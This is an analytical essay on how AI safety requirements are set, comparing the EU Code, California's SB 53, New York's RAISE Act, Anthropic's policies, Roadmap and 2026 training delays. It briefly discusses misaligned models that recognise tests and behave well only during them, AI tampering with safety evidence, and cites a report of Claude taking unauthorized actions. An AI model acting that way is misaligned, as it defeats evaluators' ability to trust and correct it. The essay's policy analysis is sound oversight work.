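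However, the company still defines the tiers, the safeguards and what counts as acceptable. It chooses its own "Security Goal", which names the attackers its security should stop. The goal has to cover insiders as well as outside criminals, but the Code does not specify how skilled those insiders are. A company might therefore still comply if its goal leaves out its most sophisticated employees. The security commitment also does not apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption is similar to the competitor clauses in the companies' own policies, but narrower.

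The Code comes closest to specifying a level when it requires a framework to be "at least state-of-the-art". This resembles the American rule about the best-performing plants, since a company that changes nothing could fall below the standard as others improve. But the EPA calculates an average from measured emissions, and nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI safeguards.

The Code's lead authors were independent experts with no financial interest in the companies, so the Code is a fair test of having outsiders write the requirement. They still worked closely with the industry. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mentions separate workshops for the companies and a principle that no measure should impose an excessive burden for its purpose. It also replaced the proposed performance indicators with sharper reporting duties. The Future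 of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the authors describe "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They asked for a review about every two years, emergency updates in rare cases, and an AI safety unit of 100 people to carry out the work.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it will do when a model reaches one, and how it protects its model weights. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

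A company can satisfy this rule with a poor justification, such as that the old safeguards were too expensive, as long as it is true. The rule mainly prevents silent changes and gives critics a justification to examine. The state can also penalise a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the leading ones.

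Making a framework enforceable may also encourage a company to promise less in it, as the incentive model predicts. Anthropic meets such requirements partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A company with two documents can put its ambitions in one and its legally binding promises in the other. This is not necessarily dishonest, but someone who reads only the ambitious document could overestimate what the law will enforce.

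The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is mostly similar to California's law. It requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office could strengthen the law over time, but the Act sets no required level of protection.

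The version that New York's legislature first passed went further, prohibiting a company from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and she signed it only after she and the legislature agreed on changes. The final text omits the prohibition and follows California's much more closely. The changes also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

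In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 followed a year later without the prohibition. Hochul had a point, because "unreasonable" is vague and a developer could not easily know in advance which risks would count. But both states dropped the limit when they could have written a clearer one.

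| Requirement | Who chooses the level of safety | What the company or plant must do |
|---|---|---|
| US car limits, 1970 | Congress | Meet a number or pay up to $10,000 per car |
| US toxic pollutant limits, 1990 | The EPA, based on the best plants | Meet the limit, and perhaps a tighter one after a review |
| EU Code of Practice | The company, within a "state-of-the-art" requirement | Plan for the next tier, and proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |
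| SB 53 | The company | Publish and follow its framework, and justify changes |
| RAISE Act | The company | Much the same, with faster incident reports and possible further rules |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to publish its own level of safety and either keep to it or change it openly. The EU Code adds outside scrutiny and a rough minimum. None of the three AI regimes sets a level of safety the way the air pollution limits do.

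### Two Anthropic proposals, six weeks apart

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed going beyond the state laws by also requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and use independent evaluators. The company had promised to publish such risk reports itself four months earlier.

In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). This threshold defines how bad a situation must be before the government can act,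 but it doesn't specify how strong a company's safeguards should be.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) identifies several other weaknesses. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have had to consider the harm to the developer. Evaluators could have certified themselves, so companies could have looked for the cheapest and least demanding one. The department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could have made stricter rules. Hashim did find its provisions on security and automated AI research better than those of a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act.

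Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft only put the June proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He agreed to revise the part about state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, which quotes him, argues that circulating such a weak starting point was itself a mistake.

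Amodei's essay of November 30 was much more ambitious. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants the law to require:

- **Risk assessments:** companies would assess the risk each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside testing:** government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
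- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would have roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices.
- **A speed limit:** companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing:** the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants auditors to test the protection of model weights with simulated attacks, and the government to block models that pass capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He did not say how large those improvements should be, or what makes a risk unacceptable. Whoever defines those terms will decide whether the standard requires what is sufficient for safety or what developers can achieve.

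The speed limit is the most specific part, at perhaps 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days that Anthropic has promised to wait on its own. A company may support a stricter rule for everyone than it would adopt alone, because a shared rule does not make it fall behind its competitors. This is the main advantage of having a legislature write the requirement, and it holds even if legislators know no more about AI than the companies do.

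### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the rules would create fixed costs that large companies can absorb, but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The cost of an evaluator or a risk assessment falls more heavily on a small company. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Amodei's proposals are for frontier developers. A federal law with a similar cutoff would spare most start-ups. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress extended the rules to every business that modifies a small model. Some safety advocates might want that, because people can strip the safeguards from models they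 download.

People also use "regulatory capture" to mean that an industry gets the lenient rules it wants. This is the kind that matters for drift, and Anthropic's October draft is a better example of it than Amodei's essay. The two kinds can occur together, since a law could require so much paperwork that small rivals struggle while requiring little actual safety from anyone.

Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Laws drafted by those companies deserve some of that caution too. The leaked bill would have limited the government's power over the company that wrote it, and the company promised changes only after public criticism.

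### How drift can return through the law

Karnofsky observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require something AI companies already do than something none of them does. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safeguard is feasible without slowing the industry down. If he is right, a company that weakens its own safeguards may also weaken what the law later requires of all AI companies.

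The state laws fit this description well. Anthropic says the companies' voluntary frameworks helped inform SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code, all of which require companies to publish or maintain such frameworks. Neither governor accepted the prohibitions on unreasonable risk, which would have gone beyond existing practice. Anthropic's June proposal for mandatory risk reports also followed its own practice.

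Basing law on existing practice can work well. The 1990 pollution rules deliberately did so and achieved far more than the health standard they replaced, because Congress required every plant to match the best ones. A law that made every AI developer match the most careful company on each safeguard would probably be a considerable improvement, since some have not published a full framework.

But the method works less well with only a few companies. On the earlier scale, a safeguard of 90 would make the risk acceptably low. If the five best developers have safeguards of 50, 45, 45, 40 and 40, a rule based on their average would require 44. If the leader then cut its safeguard from 50 to 40, the required level would fall to 42. One chemical plant among hundreds can hardly affect the limit for its industry, but a leading AI company can, and its executives know it. Even if nobody tries to influence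 the rule, it cannot require 90 until somebody has built safeguards that strong.

The car limits of 1970 show that legislators can sometimes require more than anyone is already doing. Those legislators had public concern about smog, a specific number, and suppliers who said meeting it was feasible. As of December 2026, public concern about AI has grown, but Congress has no agreed number to write into law. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to make AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs quoted by Stanton, expects the administration to veto whatever they pass.

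Congress addressed the limits of existing practice in 1990 by requiring the EPA to review the remaining risk later and ask whether matching the best plants was enough. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent. Amodei's proposed government testing comes closest, but only if the testers can decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

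## Leaving future requirements open

Outside authors know no more than the companies do about models that nobody has built. Anyone writing a requirement in advance can either guess what will be sufficient or settle only the parts they are sure of and leave the rest until the capability is closer. Leaving parts open avoids promising something that turns out to be impossible or pointless. But somebody has to settle those parts eventually, and if that person works for the company, they will face the same pressure as someone revising a finished requirement.

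### When to settle the details

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the two approaches in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A law against driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers set the limit before anyone drives. A law against driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides what counts as excessive afterwards, when it judges a particular driver. "Open standard" is a safer name here, because the distinction between sufficient and achievable standards is a separate one.

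In Kaplow's analysis, a rule costs more to write and an open standard costs more to apply, so the choice depends largely on how often the question will come up. Suppose experts need 40 days to write a rule and one day to apply it to each new model, while judging a model under an open standard takes them 10 days. For n models, the costs in days are:

Rule: 40 + n

Open standard: 10n

The rule takes less work overall if the question comes up for five or more models. If it comes up for only one or two, most of the work on the rule is wasted. How easily people can find out what the law requires also matters. A driver can read a speed limit but has to guess what speed a court will consider excessive.

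For AI safeguards, these considerations conflict. Only a few models reach a new level of danger each year, and they differ from one another, which favours waiting. But filters against biological weapons advice now apply to one release after another, so a detailed rule about them would be worth the effort. Security against hostile states may take years to build, so engineers need to know the required level long before any model needs it, when the evidence is weakest.

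Kaplow assumes that a court will settle the content of an open standard. But a company that judges its own models under its own policy settles that content itself, and it can do so after it has acted, when it decides whether it complied.

Economists have studied the same problem in business deals. Two firms that sign a long contract cannot foresee everything, so the contract is incomplete. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that the outcome depends on who holds the *residual control rights*, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract does not settle. The owner of the factory or machine normally holds these rights.

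Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) applied the idea to private prisons in *The Proper Scope of Government*. A government can write the number of beds into a contract, but it cannot fully specify how guards should treat prisoners. The contractor keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to cut costs wherever the contract leaves it free to. The same freedom gives it a reason to find better methods. Hart and colleagues conclude that private control works worst where cutting costs can do serious damage that the contract cannot prevent.

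Under a safety policy, the company is in the contractor's position, even though the policy is not a contract. The company owns the model, decides whatever the policy leaves open, and avoids the cost of any safeguard it leaves out.

### Four designs

Companies have tried several ways of leaving a requirement open.

| Design | Settled now | Left open | Who settles the rest | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
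| Blank tier | That a stricter tier will exist | The safeguards in it | The company, by a promised point | The company drops the promise, or fills the tier with what it already has |
| Required argument | The conclusion a developer must support | The evidence and the safeguards | The developer, perhaps with a reviewer | A weak argument passes |
| Near-term public goals | Tasks with dates | Everything after those tasks | The company, as it finishes them | The goals are easy or badly chosen |
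| Company plan beside industry recommendations | The plan, and a stricter account of what would keep risk low | Whether anyone has to follow the recommendations | Legislators, or companies acting together | The recommendations never bind anyone |

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, then dropped the promise two months before reaching ASL-3. The weakness of leaving a tier undefined is that the company may benefit from keeping it that way, so a lot depends on what happens if the capability arrives before the requirements are written.

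A comparable case is American sales law, where a court will usually supply a reasonable price if a contract omits one, but will generally refuse to enforce a contract that omits the quantity. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989) calls the quantity rule a *penalty default*. The parties dislike the result so much that they specify the quantity themselves.

OpenAI's rule for its Critical level was a penalty default, because the company had to halt development until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI still didn't write them until Astra was waiting for release. A penalty default is also weak when the company facing the penalty can rewrite the policy.

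A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. British regulators adopted the method for offshore oil after explosions and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Inspectors had mostly been checking platforms against detailed regulations. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that each operator instead be required to identify the hazards of its own platform and show that it had them under control. The regulator must now accept an operator's safety case before the operator can run a platform.

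Anthropic's recommendations for the industry have the same form. At each capability threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" that a particular kind of catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. It found lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models, but still uses them to describe the protection on its existing models. A list that a company writes after building the safeguards records what the company achieved, so it cannot serve as an advance requirement.

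Anthropic has a reasonable case against lists of requirements. Its preparations for ASL-3 concentrated on a few prominent security measures, and Karnofsky suspects that duller and perhaps more useful work suffered. But because a list is rigid, it is also harder for a company to relax without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledges a related difficulty, that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

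Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives an example of such an argument. It supports its conclusion about misaligned models with eight claims, one of which is that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely. That claim rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a study of how the company trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic says two of the four show only that the problem is "somewhat unlikely".

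Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of the four would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four miss it is

0.3⁴ = 0.81%

If one weakness causes them all to fail together, the chance is still 30%. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them could undermine several kinds of evidence at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. Readers cannot tell from the conclusion alone how much the argument depends on independence, so a reviewer has to work through its whole structure.

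Without a demanding reviewer, a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards marked "open" when it handed over its work.

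Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that the company intends to meet, mostly within about a year. Anthropic sets new goals as it completes the old ones, much as the military tries to buy weapons in increments. It says these are "not hard commitments" but goals against which it will openly grade itself. It also says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. Anthropic does not have to stop anything if it misses a goal, and Williams and Freund note that the company says only that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

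Anthropic's policy puts the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in another. The recommendations are stricter than the plans at the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. The company expects to meet its recommendations continuously for the lower biological weapons threshold and for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, but doesn't guarantee it.

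Anthropic thinks the best way to implement the recommendations would be for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether each argument is adequate. This leaves the most important decision to a regulator that does not yet exist. Until one does, Anthropic controls the recommendations, which it expects to "evolve significantly". They could drift as its promises did, and with less protest, because no one has to comply with them.

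### Karnofsky's case for achievable goals

Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction a company can get for a given amount of commercial harm, though he does not value the profits for their own sake. He expects a burdensome requirement that makes people only slightly safer to backfire, because it takes up the time of the employees who care most about safety and do most of the compliance work. He also expects colleagues who find it unreasonable to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and some to resent safety work in general.

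A good goal should be ambitious, achievable and *robustly beneficial*, meaning still worth pursuing if the future differs from what its authors expected. Strong protection for model weights might not be robustly beneficial if broader security would be a better use of the effort. When Karnofsky and his colleagues wrote the Roadmap, they asked the people who would do each task whether they thought it was feasible. They also tried to imagine circumstances in which they would regret the promise.

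Critics inside Anthropic asked whether such goals would motivate anyone now that the company no longer threatens to stop development if it misses them. Karnofsky believes that the threat was never the main motivation. Under the old policy, he says, people made progress because everyone knew that the company's leaders had publicly committed to a goal, so anyone who got in its way could expect trouble. Embarrassment and bad performance reviews can still motivate people. He also noticed that after the company published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, people who wanted to change one of them would mention having to explain the change in the next update.

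Research on motivation supports part of this. *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (Locke and Latham, 2002) summarises 35 years of studies. People given specific, difficult goals did better than people told to do their best. Harder goals generally led to better performance, until people reached the limit of their ability or stopped being committed to the goal. Most of the studies involved individuals or small groups with well-defined tasks, so they are weaker evidence about a whole company working on safety.

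Evidence also supports his worry about badly chosen goals. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes how Sears told its car repair staff in the early 1990s to bring in $147 an hour. The goal was ambitious and achievable, and staff met it partly by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. A safety team required to find a set number of flaws could likewise look for the easy ones.

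### How much an achievable goal can leave undone

Karnofsky's argument depends on how much partial protection reduces risk. On the earlier scale, a safeguard of 90 would make the risk acceptably low. Suppose a company now has 40 and adopts an achievable goal of 55. If the chance of catastrophe falls steadily from 10% with no protection to 1% at 90, reaching the goal lowers it from 6% to 4.5%. This gain is substantial, and it would be foolish to give it up for a promise of 90 that the company will abandon. But if the chance stays near 10% until protection reaches about 80, reaching the goal barely reduces it.

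Karnofsky expects incremental improvements to help, because he rejects the idea that companies must either adopt dramatically better safeguards or face almost certain disaster. This seems right for jailbreaks, where each improvement stops some of the less capable attackers. It is less convincing for theft by a determined state, which he thinks no company could prevent soon without drastically slowing down. He still wants companies to publish what would be sufficient, and the industry column is meant to keep people from mistaking 55 for 90.

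Another objection is that the company writes the goals and then judges its own work. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but does not assess whether the results were any good.

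External reviewers of the risk reports are a stronger check. Anthropic's policy requires that they have no financial interest in the company and lets them publish their disagreements, including those about redactions, but they cannot block a decision. In 2026 METR's reviewers publicly disputed Anthropic's description of its acceleration, although the company had redacted most of their best evidence. METR had secured the right to disclose that redaction, so readers at least knew that evidence was missing.

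The rest of the staff could act as another check, but Anthropic narrowed that check in July 2026. It had promised to share fully unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance employees, and now promises to share them with at least 200. The company cites the sensitivity of the information and its own growth. Both reasons are plausible, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading.

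Karnofsky has the most trouble answering the objection that a company left free to do the right thing can also do nothing. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, considers flexibility the fundamental design principle of the 2026 policy. Karnofsky admits that the policy does not force a company to write good risk reports or a good Roadmap. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' documents and put pressure on the companies with the worst ones, and says that the amount of pressure will depend on how worried people are about AI. This could work for a prominent company that wants a reputation for safety, but it gives a company that does not care about its reputation very little reason to change.

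### The Roadmap's record

According to its update page, Anthropic had met two of its Roadmap goals by April 2, 2026. It had launched its ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects, which made the Roadmap stricter.

The clearest slip was in one of those projects. Anthropic finished its inventory of what extreme security would require, but only after postponing it by more than four months. The company gave a safety reason, so it arguably kept its promise not to weaken goals merely because they were hard. But almost any delay frees a team for other useful work, so a company can nearly always find such a reason.

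The best result so far is the automated system for finding jailbreaks, which had to match all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. The goal covered filters for chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison Anthropic describes used its biological weapons filters. Anthropic chose the goal, built the system and declared the result, but the system beat the outsiders so consistently that a stricter judge would probably have agreed that it met the goal.

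These four goals are too few to show whether the Roadmap is ambitious. If a company has an independent 70% chance of meeting each goal, it will meet all of them about 24% of the time when there are four, but only about 3% of the time when there are ten. If the company meets every goal for several years, the goals were probably too easy. It would be a better sign if the company missed some goals and reported this openly.

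The jailbreak goal also shows that a company can meet a safety goal and still lack sufficient protection. It measured how well Anthropic finds weaknesses in its filters, and a company can become excellent at that while many weaknesses remain. Meeting it was therefore not evidence that the filters were strong enough. On November 30, less than two months after Anthropic met the goal, Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He may have meant different classifiers, and better testing may have helped the company find the problem.

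### What the policy required in November 2026

Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated research. The policy listed what the company then had to do, alongside a much more demanding list for the industry.

| Concern | Anthropic's plan | Industry recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Fund and complete ambitious security research | A strong argument that theft will not significantly help even state-backed teams cause a catastrophe, probably requiring about SL4 |
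| Insiders | Keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models | Even people with the highest access, including the chief executive, cannot get significant help in causing a catastrophe |
| Misaligned models | Assess models systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and test whether the assessments can be fooled | A strong argument that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, allowing for the possibility that AI tampered with the evidence |
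| Jailbreaks | Find them better than the bug bounty participants do | Even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to succeed reliably |

Anthropic could complete its whole plan and still fall far short of its recommendations, because the plan mostly consists of activities and the recommendations mostly describe results. The gap is especially large for insiders. In 2025 the company had excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, but its recommendation for this threshold covers everyone up to the chief executive.

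Anthropic had already done some of what its plan required. It had finished the jailbreak work in October and was well into its security projects. The policy set no date for completing the rest and required no delay. Its conditional promises to delay applied only if the company was clearly ahead or all its close competitors had strong safeguards. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Zinner, writing two days later, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

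### What Anthropic actually delayed

Twenty days after the announcement, Amodei's essay disclosed several delays, which news reports partly conflated. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) instead applies the six weeks to *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the company had pushed back training by at least six weeks.

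| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | From November to January, at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety |
| General release of new frontier models | Until it improves its misuse classifiers, with no date given |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
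| Use of new frontier models to train their successors | Two weeks for each model, on a trial basis |

Anthropic therefore delayed training as well as release, a more serious step than postponing a product launch. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But the pause in general releases does not withdraw models already on sale, and postponing one model's pretraining does not in itself stop later stages of training on others.

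Nolan reports that Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers may matter more than the six weeks because they change what the company can achieve when the next requirement takes effect.

The policy required none of these delays. Amodei said the company decided to postpone training to hold itself to a higher standard, not in response to a particular incident. The company slowed down without a binding promise, but this is only one decision, by a chief executive who two months earlier had publicly called for the industry to slow down. More than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, so the company was under some of the outside pressure that Karnofsky hopes for.

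The delay may also have cost less than people assume. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to Ortutay. Investors evidently did not panic, though the rise does not show that they like delays, since the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and the essay covered much else. If a careful company can slow down for several weeks without much financial damage, some safeguards it considers unachievable may be within reach.

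The delays fall far short of the industry recommendation, which called for the company to make a strong argument about theft, insiders and misalignment. In January, the company will instead ask whether it is satisfied with its progress. It may apply a demanding internal test, but unless it publishes the test, outsiders will not know whether it resumed training because its safeguards had improved or because a competitor was catching up.

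An earlier pause had clearer conditions for ending. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job, so the engineers knew in advance what they had to complete.

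### Keeping an open requirement from becoming an empty one

An open requirement needs a date or event by which someone must fill it, and an unwelcome consequence if nobody does. In 1984, Congress gave the EPA until May 1990 to decide how companies must treat hundreds of hazardous wastes before burying them. If the agency missed the final deadline for a waste, companies could no longer bury that waste. The EPA met the deadline. Under the 1970 air pollution law, which had no such consequence for delay, it had set limits for only seven pollutants in twenty years.

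The default got the requirements written but did not make them sufficient. The EPA based most of the treatment standards on the best technology that companies had already demonstrated. An automatic halt would probably have a similar effect on an AI company, which would hurry to write requirements around whatever safeguards it could manage. Those requirements would still be better than none, because critics could compare the safeguards with the danger.

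Anthropic has set some dates without attaching consequences. For example, its October Roadmap promises a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company could attach a consequence by committing not to start the next pretraining run until it has published the framework.

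The requirement also needs a named person or body to decide whether an argument is good enough, preferably one that would not lose by refusing. The British offshore regulator has this role for oil platforms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a possible candidate, since its members are not supposed to have a financial stake in the company. The trust can already request an external review and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic could also require the trust's consent before resuming a paused training run.

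Trustees would still depend on the company for information, and they might hesitate to seriously damage an organisation they believe in. The EPA avoided closing chemical plants even though it owned none. An honest refusal is more likely when the decider would not bear the resulting losses, but the decider also needs staff who can examine the evidence and some protection from the people a refusal would anger.

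Finally, the company should publish the gap between what it thinks would be sufficient and what it has in place. Anthropic's policy already partly does this. Its risk reports must discuss, where relevant, whether the company has crossed a threshold in its industry recommendations and whether it believes it meets the matching safeguards. They must also report any Roadmap goals the company missed.

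A useful statement would name the recommended level, the level the company has reached, its reason for going ahead and when it expects to close the gap. The security details would have to be fairly general, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help thieves, but "below SL4" reveals little and an outside reviewer could check the rest. The company should also keep measuring itself against the recommendation that applied when it crossed the threshold, so that it can't close the gap by lowering the recommendation.

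Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and released the last one in August 2026, so it has until February 2027 to publish its next full comparison. It may have resumed pretraining a month before that deadline.
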